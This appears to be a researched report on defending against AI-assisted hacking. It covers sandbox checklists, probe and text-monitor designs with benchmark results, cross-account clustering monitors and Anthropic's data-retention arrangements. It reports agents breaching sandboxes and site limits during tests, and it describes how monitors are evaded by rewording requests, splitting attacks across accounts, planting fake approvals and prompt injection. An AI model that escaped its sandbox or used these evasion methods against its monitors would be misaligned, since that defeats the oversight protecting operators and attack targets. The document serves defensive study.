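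The form is an example of what an approved list can't prevent. If the list includes the police website, the agent can open its pages and, unless the proxy allows only reading, fill in its forms without exploiting any flaw. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent a repeat in those tests, but it doesn't restrict agents doing ordinary work inside the company, some of which also need the web.

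Anthropic had already found more serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Everyone was relying on that isolation, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

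This went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. The search missed some records, and Anthropic discovered the fourth case, from January, only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records. But a single attempt to connect before the test would have shown that the sandbox had a network connection, without the need to search millions of records.

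Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent tests that had run in its own sandboxing software. It found no agent that had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources, but it did find several configuration mistakes that agents had used.

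### A checklist before a run

The three organisations had different barriers, but simple checks would probably have exposed most of the weaknesses. Someone who didn't build the environment should run these checks, from inside the sandbox where possible.

1. Try to connect to an outside address that the agent shouldn't be able to reach. A configuration file shows only what someone intended, and Anthropic's partner had intended no connection.
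2. List every service that the agent can reach, then everything that each of those services can reach. If anything on the second list is on the internet, assume that the agent may get there too.
3. Look for any place where two separate runs can both write, such as a shared mirror or a public website. Remove it or make it read-only.
4. Check that approved websites can't receive forms, files or messages from the agent, unless the task requires it.
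5. Search the sandbox for credentials. Each should belong to this run alone, expire soon and open nothing that the task doesn't need.
6. Make sure that a person can solve the task without breaking the rules. If some tasks may be impossible, tell the agent that it can stop and report that it's stuck.
7. Set off an alert on purpose. See how long it takes to reach someone who has the authority to stop the run.
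8. Use the stop switch on a trial run, and confirm from outside that every copy of the agent has stopped and its credentials no longer work.

An environment that fails the first check isn't ready for an agent with hacking skills, even if it passes all the others. If it fails the sixth, dropping a task may be enough to fix it, although impossible tasks contributed to what happened at both OpenAI and AISI.

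The team should repeat the checks after any change to the environment, including an urgent repair. OpenAI brought its rebuilt mirror online early on 6 July with the known weaknesses fixed, but its agents regained internet access in less than two days.

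## Monitoring a session while it runs

A provider can't confine an agent that runs on a criminal's own computers, but it can check each of its model's replies before sending it, and the agent can't take its next step until that reply arrives. Monitors can do this checking by scoring the session as it runs. Some analyze the conversation, while others analyze the numbers that the model computes as it processes it.

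### Text monitors and probes

A *text monitor* is usually a second language model. The provider gives it a policy and the conversation so far, and it returns a score for how likely the latest part of the conversation is to break the policy. It can use context, such as an earlier message that named the target, and it can give a reviewer the reasons for its score.

A text monitor is also easy to update. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes an OpenAI model that takes the policy as part of its input, so the provider can change the rules by rewriting them. A traditional classifier learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples and usually needs retraining when they change. Easy updates matter because rules in this field can change quickly, as when Anthropic changed its rule on searching for flaws within weeks of publishing it.

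The drawback is how much text the monitor has to read. A long agent session contains hundreds of thousands of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that language models process. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service. Checking also takes time, so either the user waits for the monitor's verdict or the agent acts before it arrives.

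A *probe* avoids most of this work. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, which encode information about the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds only its own arithmetic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a simple probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Using the 4-billion-parameter version as a text monitor would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

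Early probes were less accurate than good text monitors. In 2025, Anthropic found that simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The probes needed almost no extra computation, but a classifier that small is fairly weak. On a different task, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) found that a simple probe beat text monitors at predicting whether a reasoning model's final answer would be unsafe, and could make this prediction before the model had finished reasoning.

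Probes may also become more useful as text becomes less informative. Text monitors often rely on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought. A probe doesn't need the model to write down its plans, although the activations it reads could in principle become misleading too.

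A probe has to be trained for a particular model, which requires labelled examples and access to that model's activations. A company that uses Claude or GPT over the internet can therefore run a text monitor on its own agents but not a probe. A probe also gives a score without an explanation, so a reviewer who receives a score of 0.97 has to read the session to find out what went wrong.

Combining the methods can ease some of these problems. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends asking the model a question about the text and then probing its activations, if the provider has the computing power to spare. Such a probe needs fewer labelled examples.

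### Chaining a cheap monitor to an expensive one

Large providers more often run a probe on all traffic and send only the sessions it flags to a text monitor. The probe can then be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Anthropic tested such a chain on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and that the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a text classifier on everything. The two monitors tended to make different mistakes, so Anthropic averages their scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The attacks in these tests were questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results support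 the design but don't show how well it catches hackers.

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested their probes on cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash, monitoring only what the user had sent, not the model's reply. The probe allowed requests that scored below a lower threshold, flagged those above a higher one, and passed the rest to a text monitor. This combination made slightly fewer errors than the text monitor alone, though the margins of error overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

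Long prompts were the main difficulty. The researchers hid harmful requests in prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of them harmless code. A probe that took a weighted average over the whole prompt missed 88% of these attacks because the harmless code outweighed the harmful requests. A similar probe that used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3%. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Google and Anthropic now use chains that start with a probe.

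OpenAI's monitoring system has more stages: activation probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). It monitors OpenAI's own agents for misbehaviour, not customers for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Presumably the later stages use most of that, since probes need so little.

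### How the Iris Cyber Probe works

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection AI described a probe for its model Beam. According to Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, the Iris Cyber Probe follows an agent's whole session, including the user's requests, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, against roughly 501 billion in Beam. At each token, it goes through four steps:

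1. Extract features. The probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam and condenses them into 64 numbers, or *features*. Training determines which combinations of activations are worth keeping.
2. Update its memory. The probe has a *recurrent state*, a list of 128 numbers that summarises the session so far. It calculates a new candidate value, c, for each number and a fraction, g, that controls how much of the old value to replace. The new state is u = (1 − g) × old state + g × c.
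3. Calculate a score. The formula is p = σ(w·u + b). The probe multiplies each number in the state u by a learned weight in w, adds the results together and then adds a constant, b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05.
4. Compare the score with a threshold. There is one threshold for the user's requests and another for the model's assistance. The probe raises an alert at the first token whose score is above the relevant one.

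The memory lets the probe treat the same command differently in different sessions. Deleting a database is routine if the user has been cleaning up test data, but not if they have just broken in. The state also stays the same size, so the probe does no more work on the 200,000th token than on the second.

Reflection AI trained the probe on about 52,000 conversations. Some came from deployment and some from outside suppliers, and an automated attacker generated the rest by trying to get agents to do harmful things. A language model divided each conversation into *chunks*, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then worked through a set of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer was uncertain, the judge could continue with each possible answer, and it labelled the chunk only if both led to the same verdict. The final training set contained just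 over a million labelled chunks, of which about 234,000 were harmful.

Labelling chunks is more work than labelling whole sessions, but a session label doesn't show where the harm is. If an hour of ordinary programming ends in a theft, the programming gets the same "harmful" label as the theft. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes on each kind of label and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, and the one trained on session labels scored 0.64. The session-label probe was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95.

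The researchers set the thresholds using 3,846 harmless sessions that they hadn't trained the probe on. They chose thresholds that would flag at most 5% of these sessions, or 192, and kept the thresholds fixed for all later tests. They calibrated the text monitors the same way, so every monitor had the same limit on false alarms.

### What the probe caught

Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, was the strongest text monitor in the main test at this setting. The researchers gave it a detailed cyber policy.

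| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless test sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's 20-point lead on harmful chunks overstates its advantage over Kimi K3, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks and the two monitors were almost equally good at identifying harmful sessions. The probe's advantages at this setting are that it is better at finding where the harm occurs and uses far less computation. It performs about 700,000 operations per token, while Kimi K3 performs about 200 billion for each token it reads for the first time.

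The gap between the probe and Kimi K3 is wider at a stricter setting, which a busy provider would probably need. With thresholds meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%. Part of that gap arose because Kimi K3 gives whole-number scores. Many sessions tied, so its threshold had to be set where it flagged fewer than 1% of harmless sessions.

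The ordinary coding sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection of real programmers' work with AI agents. The probe flagged 18 of the 3,217 harmless sessions, and the text monitor, Kimi K3, flagged one. The comparison isn't quite even, because the text monitor gave most whole sessions a single score, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token. Still, a provider that cared only about not disturbing programmers would choose the text monitor.

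The researchers also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's other safeguards. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had made 15,507 attempts, of which 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. The probe flagged all but 87 of the successful attacks by the end of the response, which would have cut the success rate to 0.56%. It flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before Beam began its answer, early enough for a provider to withhold the whole answer.

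The probe slows the service more than its computation alone would, because the service has to wait for each score before releasing the token. Reflection AI ran Beam on four graphics processors and simulated up to 64 users at once. When the probe shared one of these processors, Beam's output at 64 users fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but this requires 25% more processors.

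### Where the results may not hold

A judge model produced the labels for both training and testing, so the 93.1% figure measures agreement with that model, not with human experts. Some of the labels seem wrong. The researchers looked at chunks of harmful sessions that the judge had labeled harmless but the probe had flagged, and many appeared to contain harm. These mistakes make the probe look worse than it is, but the test can't reveal kinds of attack that both the judge and the probe miss.

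Shade's attacks were also easier to catch than a determined attacker's would be, because Shade was not told what the probe had flagged and so could not adapt. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours it attempted, at least one successful attack went unflagged. A real attacker needs only one such attack and can keep trying until one succeeds without being flagged.

Google's results suggest that rewording harmful requests can make them much harder to detect. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories, in a single attempt and with no feedback from the probe. Their chosen probe missed about 9% of plain attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones. The text monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks.

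Text monitors also did better than the Iris probe on isolated requests, where there is no long session for a recurrent state to summarise. On a test of single questions about attack techniques, all three text monitors separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the probe when false alarms had to stay low. The probe at the strict setting caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while the text monitor GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. A provider whose customers mostly ask single questions would therefore benefit less from this probe than a provider that serves agents.

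### Alerts that come too late

A harmful session counts as caught even if the monitor raises its first alert on the last line. The Iris probe caught 94.1% of the 2,828 harmful test sessions. Its first alert came before the first harmful chunk in 279 sessions, within it in 1,586, and after it in 795 (28% of the total). It raised no alert in the other 168. An alert after the first harmful chunk may still be useful if the attacker has more to do, but it can't bring back stolen data.

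In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi propose a way to measure whether monitors raise alerts at the right time. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated agent sessions. Each harmful session has a *harm window*, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alert falls inside the window.

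In one example, an agent helps a user steal passwords with a fake email. It drafts the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords and logs in. At message 67 it commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does so. The window for a useful alert therefore runs from message 25 to message 68, since an alert at message 1 would have no evidence behind it and one at message 71 would come after the data was sent.

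The researchers tested only text monitors, allowing each to flag up to 10% of harmless sessions. One monitor read the whole conversation and caught 96% of attacks in which the user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Even with the threshold that gave it the best timing, its first alert fell inside the window in only 17% of those attacks. The best-timed monitor reached 50%. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same sessions they tested on.

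Nearly all the mistimed alerts were early. Many came only slightly early, on the user's message just before the agent acted. The benchmark counts such an alert as a failure because the agent might still refuse, but a provider could reasonably consider the timing ideal. For that reason, the Iris probe is designed to flag harmful requests. When the Oxford researchers accepted alerts up to four messages before the window, the scores of the monitors they rechecked rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

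Some early alerts would be a nuisance, though. The researchers made versions of the harmful sessions in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have started doing harm. Most monitors that were told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these. A provider that closes a session after the model has refused gains little and may lose an honest customer who asked a clumsy question.

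Judging the agent's actions is still better than judging only what the conversation is about, especially when the user isn't the attacker. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A monitor that assessed the intent of the whole conversation was barely better than chance at distinguishing sessions in which the agent followed such instructions from sessions in which it ignored them. When the monitor saw the same conversation but rated only the agent's current action, it scored a harmful session higher than a harmless one about 98% of the time. Its first alert fell inside the window, typically only two messages long, in 95% of attacks.

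### A million sessions

A second stage can remove most of the false alarms that occur when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its probe catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, which is close to the Iris probe's false alarm rate on ordinary coding. A text monitor then checks every flagged session and keeps 90% of the true alerts but only 1% of the false ones.

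| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | About 5,000 |
| Still flagged after the text monitor | 81 | About 50 |

With the probe alone, fewer than one alert in 50 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, a day's alerts take about 850 hours. After the text monitor filters them, about 62% of the remaining alerts are real and the reviews take 22 hours, which three people could do in a working day. The text monitor reads only about half a percent of the traffic. But it also discards nine real attacks, so the provider misses 19 of the 100 instead of 10.

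These figures depend heavily on the provider's customers. The harmless sessions in Reflection AI's main test were harder to tell from attacks than ordinary coding sessions are, and the probe flagged 5.44% of them. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 54,000 false alerts, and the text monitor would pass on over 500 of them. A service with many penetration testers might see similar rates, unless it uses different thresholds for verified accounts.

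The assumption about the text monitor may also be too optimistic. The monitor has to dismiss 99% of the harmless sessions that the probe has flagged, and those are likely to be the most suspicious-looking ones. A provider that measures the monitor on ordinary traffic will therefore overestimate its performance, so it should test the monitor on the probe's false alarms. Anthropic's finding that probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes is encouraging, but it comes from tests on weapons questions.

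### What to do with an alert

The provider then has to decide what should happen to the session after an alert. Each of the four main options affects honest users and attackers differently.

| Response | If the alert is right | If the alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | The attacker doesn't get it, but learns that this wording failed | The user can't finish the task |
| Pause the session | The attack stops while someone or something checks it | The user waits |
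| Switch to a weaker model | The attacker gets less capable help | The user gets a worse answer |
| Send it to review | The attack continues until a reviewer acts | The user notices nothing, but a stranger may read the conversation |

Blocking makes most sense when the next step would do serious, irreversible harm, such as wiping a company's servers. If the tools run on the attacker's machines, as in the GTG-1002 case, the provider has to act before it sends the reply. Reflection AI's method, which holds back each token until the probe has scored it, would allow this if the probe detects the danger in time.

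When a monitor blocks a request, the attacker finds out immediately. They can reword the request and try again, using each refusal to learn what triggers the monitor. A provider can make this harder by suspending an account after several blocks, but an attacker with many accounts can spread the attempts across them.

A short pause is often better for agents. If an agent works for hours, a ten-second wait for a text monitor to check a tool call makes little difference. If the alert is false, the session can continue from the same point. That matters during a penetration test or an urgent repair, when stopping an agent halfway through a change could leave a client's system broken. Waiting for a person to review the alert is far more disruptive, particularly at night, so the provider should first use automated checks to clear as many false alarms as it can.

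Human involvement can be slow. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds something concerning in the work of the company's own agents, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have up to 30 more minutes to check a critical alert before pausing the work, so an agent could continue for about an hour. A pause after an hour would probably have interrupted GTG-1002's larger thefts, which took hours, but it would come much too late to prevent a single destructive command.

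Switching to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, spares honest users a refusal, so a wide safety margin inconveniences them less. It works best when the danger depends on an ability only the strongest model has, such as finding a flaw that other models miss. It is a poor response to ordinary intrusions, because GTG-1002 carried out several with the Claude models of 2025. The weaker model also needs its own monitors, including a separately trained probe.

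Sending a session to review works well when the signal is weak, such as a port scan from a new account with no stated purpose. It doesn't interrupt anyone and gives an attacker no immediate clue about the detection threshold. It also lets investigators look for patterns that no single session reveals, including attacks spread over several accounts. But if the review queue is a day long, a fast attack will be over before anyone reviews the session.

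A provider can use all four responses by setting several thresholds. It might send sessions with moderate scores to review, pause those with high scores until a text monitor has checked them, and block when both monitors flag the next step as dangerous. It could instead switch models when a request is suspicious mainly because of the skill it needs. In the example of a million sessions, blocking on the probe's score alone would interrupt about 5,000 honest users a day. If the provider paused those sessions and blocked only the ones the text monitor also flagged, most of the 5,000 would notice a delay of a few seconds, and about 50 would lose their work.

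## Finding operations split across sessions and accounts

A session monitor can classify every session correctly and still miss an attack, because an attacker can split one operation into small, ordinary-looking tasks and spread them over many sessions or accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. An administrator could have an innocent reason for either question. The two together are more worrying, but a monitor that checks one conversation at a time cannot connect them.

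Anthropic had to piece together evidence from separate sessions to understand the GTG-1002 campaign. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a newer case from the company's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

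In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University measured how much an ordinary monitor misses. They built a divided attack and ran it on hard exercises from Cybench, a public test of hacking skill. The attack solved about 37% of them, so it was effective as well as well hidden. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that caught nearly every attack confined to one conversation caught the divided attack only 20% of the time. The divided attack could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor noticed it, so it could often complete essentially the whole exploit first.

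### Grouping related requests

To catch such an attack, the provider has to compare each new request with what other accounts have been doing, and do it quickly enough to refuse the request. The monitor that Brown and colleagues designed does this in five steps:

1. Score the request. An ordinary text monitor gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Embed it. Another model turns the request and the conversation so far into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words.
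3. Join it to the nearest cluster. A *cluster* is a group of related requests, and its *centroid* is a single list of numbers that summarises the group. The monitor compares the new embedding with every centroid and puts the request in the most similar cluster. If no cluster is similar enough, it starts a new one.
4. Add up weak suspicions. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. The monitor adds the highest few scores together and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It also requires a minimum number of requests above a certain score, so one alarming request can't make up the total alone.
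5. Read across accounts. If the cluster passes both tests, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. The monitor also calls this model when the new request looks suspicious by itself but not suspicious enough to refuse outright.

Suppose a provider refuses any single request that scores above 0.8. It also reviews a cluster of requests when the five highest scores total more than 2.5 and each is at least 0.4. Five accounts ask for help with tasks that involve the same company's login server, and their requests score 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. A monitor that checks each request separately allows all five. Their scores total 2.60, so the cross-account monitor sends them to the language model, which can detect that they share a target.

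A hundred students working on the same exercise for a security course could produce the same scores as an attacker, because they use different accounts, ask similar questions and mention the same practice server. Adding up the scores can't separate the two cases, so the result depends on the model that reads the requests. Under its instructions, the model must not refuse just because someone mentions vulnerabilities or hacking competitions. It must also give more weight to harmful steps that recur across sessions than to repetition within one, and never follow instructions in the conversations it reads.

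### Why clusters save work

A monitor could instead compare each new request with every past session, but the work would grow with the number of stored sessions. If an embedding has length *d* and there are *N* stored sessions, one comparison takes about *d* multiplications, and finding the closest sessions takes about *d* × *N*. Rebuilding all the clusters from scratch may require comparing every session with every other, which takes about *d* × *N*² multiplications.

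With clusters, the monitor makes only *d* × *M* multiplications, where *M* is the number of clusters, and then sorts the *M* results. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers and the provider has stored a million sessions in 2,000 clusters. Comparing a request with every session takes a billion multiplications, while comparing it with every centroid takes two million. Rebuilding the clusters would take around a million billion, and the provider would have to repeat this for each new request.

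The saving depends on having far fewer clusters than sessions. The drawback is that a centroid blurs the differences between the requests it summarises. Two parts of one attack can end up in different clusters, and the monitor may then add up their scores separately.

Few requests reach the most resource-intensive step, in which a language model reads across accounts. In the researchers' tests, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than they would with an ordinary monitor, and the rest had to wait for the language model. A provider with many security customers might send the model more traffic, because those customers' ordinary work would give more clusters a high total.

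### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks into harmless conversations from public collections of coding-agent and web-browsing sessions. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the tests five times with new samples of harmless traffic. Both systems used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to judge the conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

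| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

The cross-account monitor did better in both conditions. At a looser setting, for example, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught 85.0% of campaigns while interrupting 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to interrupt 9.01% to catch as many, so linking accounts roughly halved the number of honest users affected.

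The cross-account monitor also flagged attacks earlier. On a measure of the slowest detections, attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before it flagged them, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The researchers counted a missed campaign as caught at its very end, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

The researchers found that the advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew very large. The table doesn't show this clearly because its rows use different false-positive rates, but the catch rates are plainly lower in the larger test. A real provider would face far more harmless sessions per attack, about 100,000 in the earlier example of 10 attacks among a million sessions. These tests don't show how much of the advantage would remain at that ratio.

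Even the lowest of these false-positive rates is too high for a large service to refuse requests automatically. A provider could instead use the clusters to choose which cases to investigate.

The tests also used a policy that prohibited exercises like those in hacking competitions. The researchers don't think providers should refuse such exercises, but they needed realistic hacking tasks that they could safely run and label. The policy made the line between harmful and harmless work clearer than it is for a provider whose customers include penetration testers. However, a stronger model than GPT-4.1 mini might interpret the evidence better.

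### Two months of attacks on the monitor

An attacker who knows how a monitor groups requests can try to keep their requests from being grouped. To prepare for this, six members of the research team spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user accounts. They could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, and could wipe the monitor's memory and start again, none of which real attackers could normally do.

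The exercise exposed two weaknesses. First, changes in wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The researchers changed the monitor to draw on a set of related clusters for each request, not just the nearest one. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and kept causing false alarms, which hurt honest users. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious evidence.

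The monitor also helped detect ordinary jailbreaks. When attackers reword a request and try again, even from new accounts, the variations are similar enough to fall into the same cluster. The monitor flagged these attempts more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More text within the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which an attacker divided a task within a single conversation. Some attackers tried to mislead the reading model by planting fake approvals and classifier results in their conversations. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. Because it missed the other 116, a provider shouldn't let the reading model's approval cancel a strong warning from another safeguard.

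The exercise was a demanding test of the design, but the people who built the monitor also attacked it, and they had a fixed set of exercises to complete. A state-backed group with months to prepare might disguise its work better. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works very hard at disguise or has strong jailbreaks can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### The conflict with privacy

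The monitor can compare a new request with an old one only if the provider has kept some record of the old one, which zero data retention rules out. Keeping only the embeddings wouldn't be enough for the design above, since the final model needs the text of the earlier requests. A provider could keep just the most suspicious extracts, which would be less intrusive than storing everything. But it would still be storing customers' words, and investigators couldn't go back to a conversation that had looked innocent at the time.

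Anthropic decided that its strongest models were too dangerous to offer without stored data, so since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days of data retention for what it calls *Covered Models*, which include every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives repeated jailbreak attempts as one reason, since an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. It also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns that can be detected only by looking across many requests.

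The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored business conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

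Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", Axios reported. It also expected the rule to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't do the same. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This overstates the law, since the GDPR regulates personal data and doesn't ban all storage of it. But a law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will keep their documents, and a 30-day retention rule would break that promise even if it were legal.

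### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta in November. Under EFS, conversations are still kept for a time, but the customer stores them.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which a customer can keep its traffic data in its own cloud account, encrypt it with its own keys, decide who has access and log each use. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen or leaked credentials.

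When the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a report called a *Safety Case*, which according to Pogorelec contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report from the company's cloud storage or through a programming interface, and can feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. The team can then read the underlying conversations, which it already holds. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review those conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

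Suppose a thief steals the login of an engineer at a bank and uses Claude in several short sessions to explore the bank's network. Each session may look like routine engineering to a monitor that checks it separately. EFS can compare the sessions and send the bank a Safety Case. The bank can ask the engineer about the work, which Anthropic's reviewers couldn't easily do. The bank can also find out whether one of its own agents has gone beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

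Warning the customer is much less useful if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic stresses in its announcement that flags go directly to the customer, but doesn't explain what happens if the customer ignores them. The risk is limited because EFS is for eligible organisations, not anonymous accounts, and the usual checks on individual requests continue. Still, a dishonest employee who handles the bank's alerts would be in a good position to hide one.

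The announcement also doesn't say whether the system can compare one customer's stored data with another's, which matters when an operation uses stolen logins from several companies. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. This presumably makes it harder to connect an attacker's sessions on Amazon with their sessions on Google.

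### What customers think of it

Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and published favourable statements from many of them. Wells Fargo said of the arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." In Pogorelec's article, Omar Santos, a distinguished engineer at Cisco, said that the balance between control and safety was critical to wider adoption in security-sensitive organisations. These customers' approval is to be expected, since they had a say in the design and Anthropic chose which statements to publish, but it does show that some of the firms with the strictest rules find the design acceptable.

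Many of them wanted their own people to review alerts. A bank's staff may already have clearance to see confidential deals, and a drug company's staff may be trained to handle safety reports. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security chief now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank can probably do that overnight, but a small company may leave a Safety Case unread over a weekend.

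Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store, read, write and transfer the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers using EFS can't submit batches of requests for later processing or use the service in which Anthropic runs their agents. A customer that encrypts the data with its own key also loses a feature that forces Covered Models to answer in a fixed format.

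EFS isn't quite equivalent to zero data retention, although Anthropic has described it as giving the same "complete privacy". Anthropic's software still reads the conversations after the model has answered. The customer also has to protect a new store of sensitive text, which an attacker who gets into its cloud account may be able to steal. Customers' lawyers also have reason to ask about a passage in Anthropic's retention rules that allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero data retention, and doesn't mention an exception for EFS.

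Smaller customers gain little from the change because the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The article also notes that Anthropic makes most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public, which gave it good commercial reasons to accommodate large customers.

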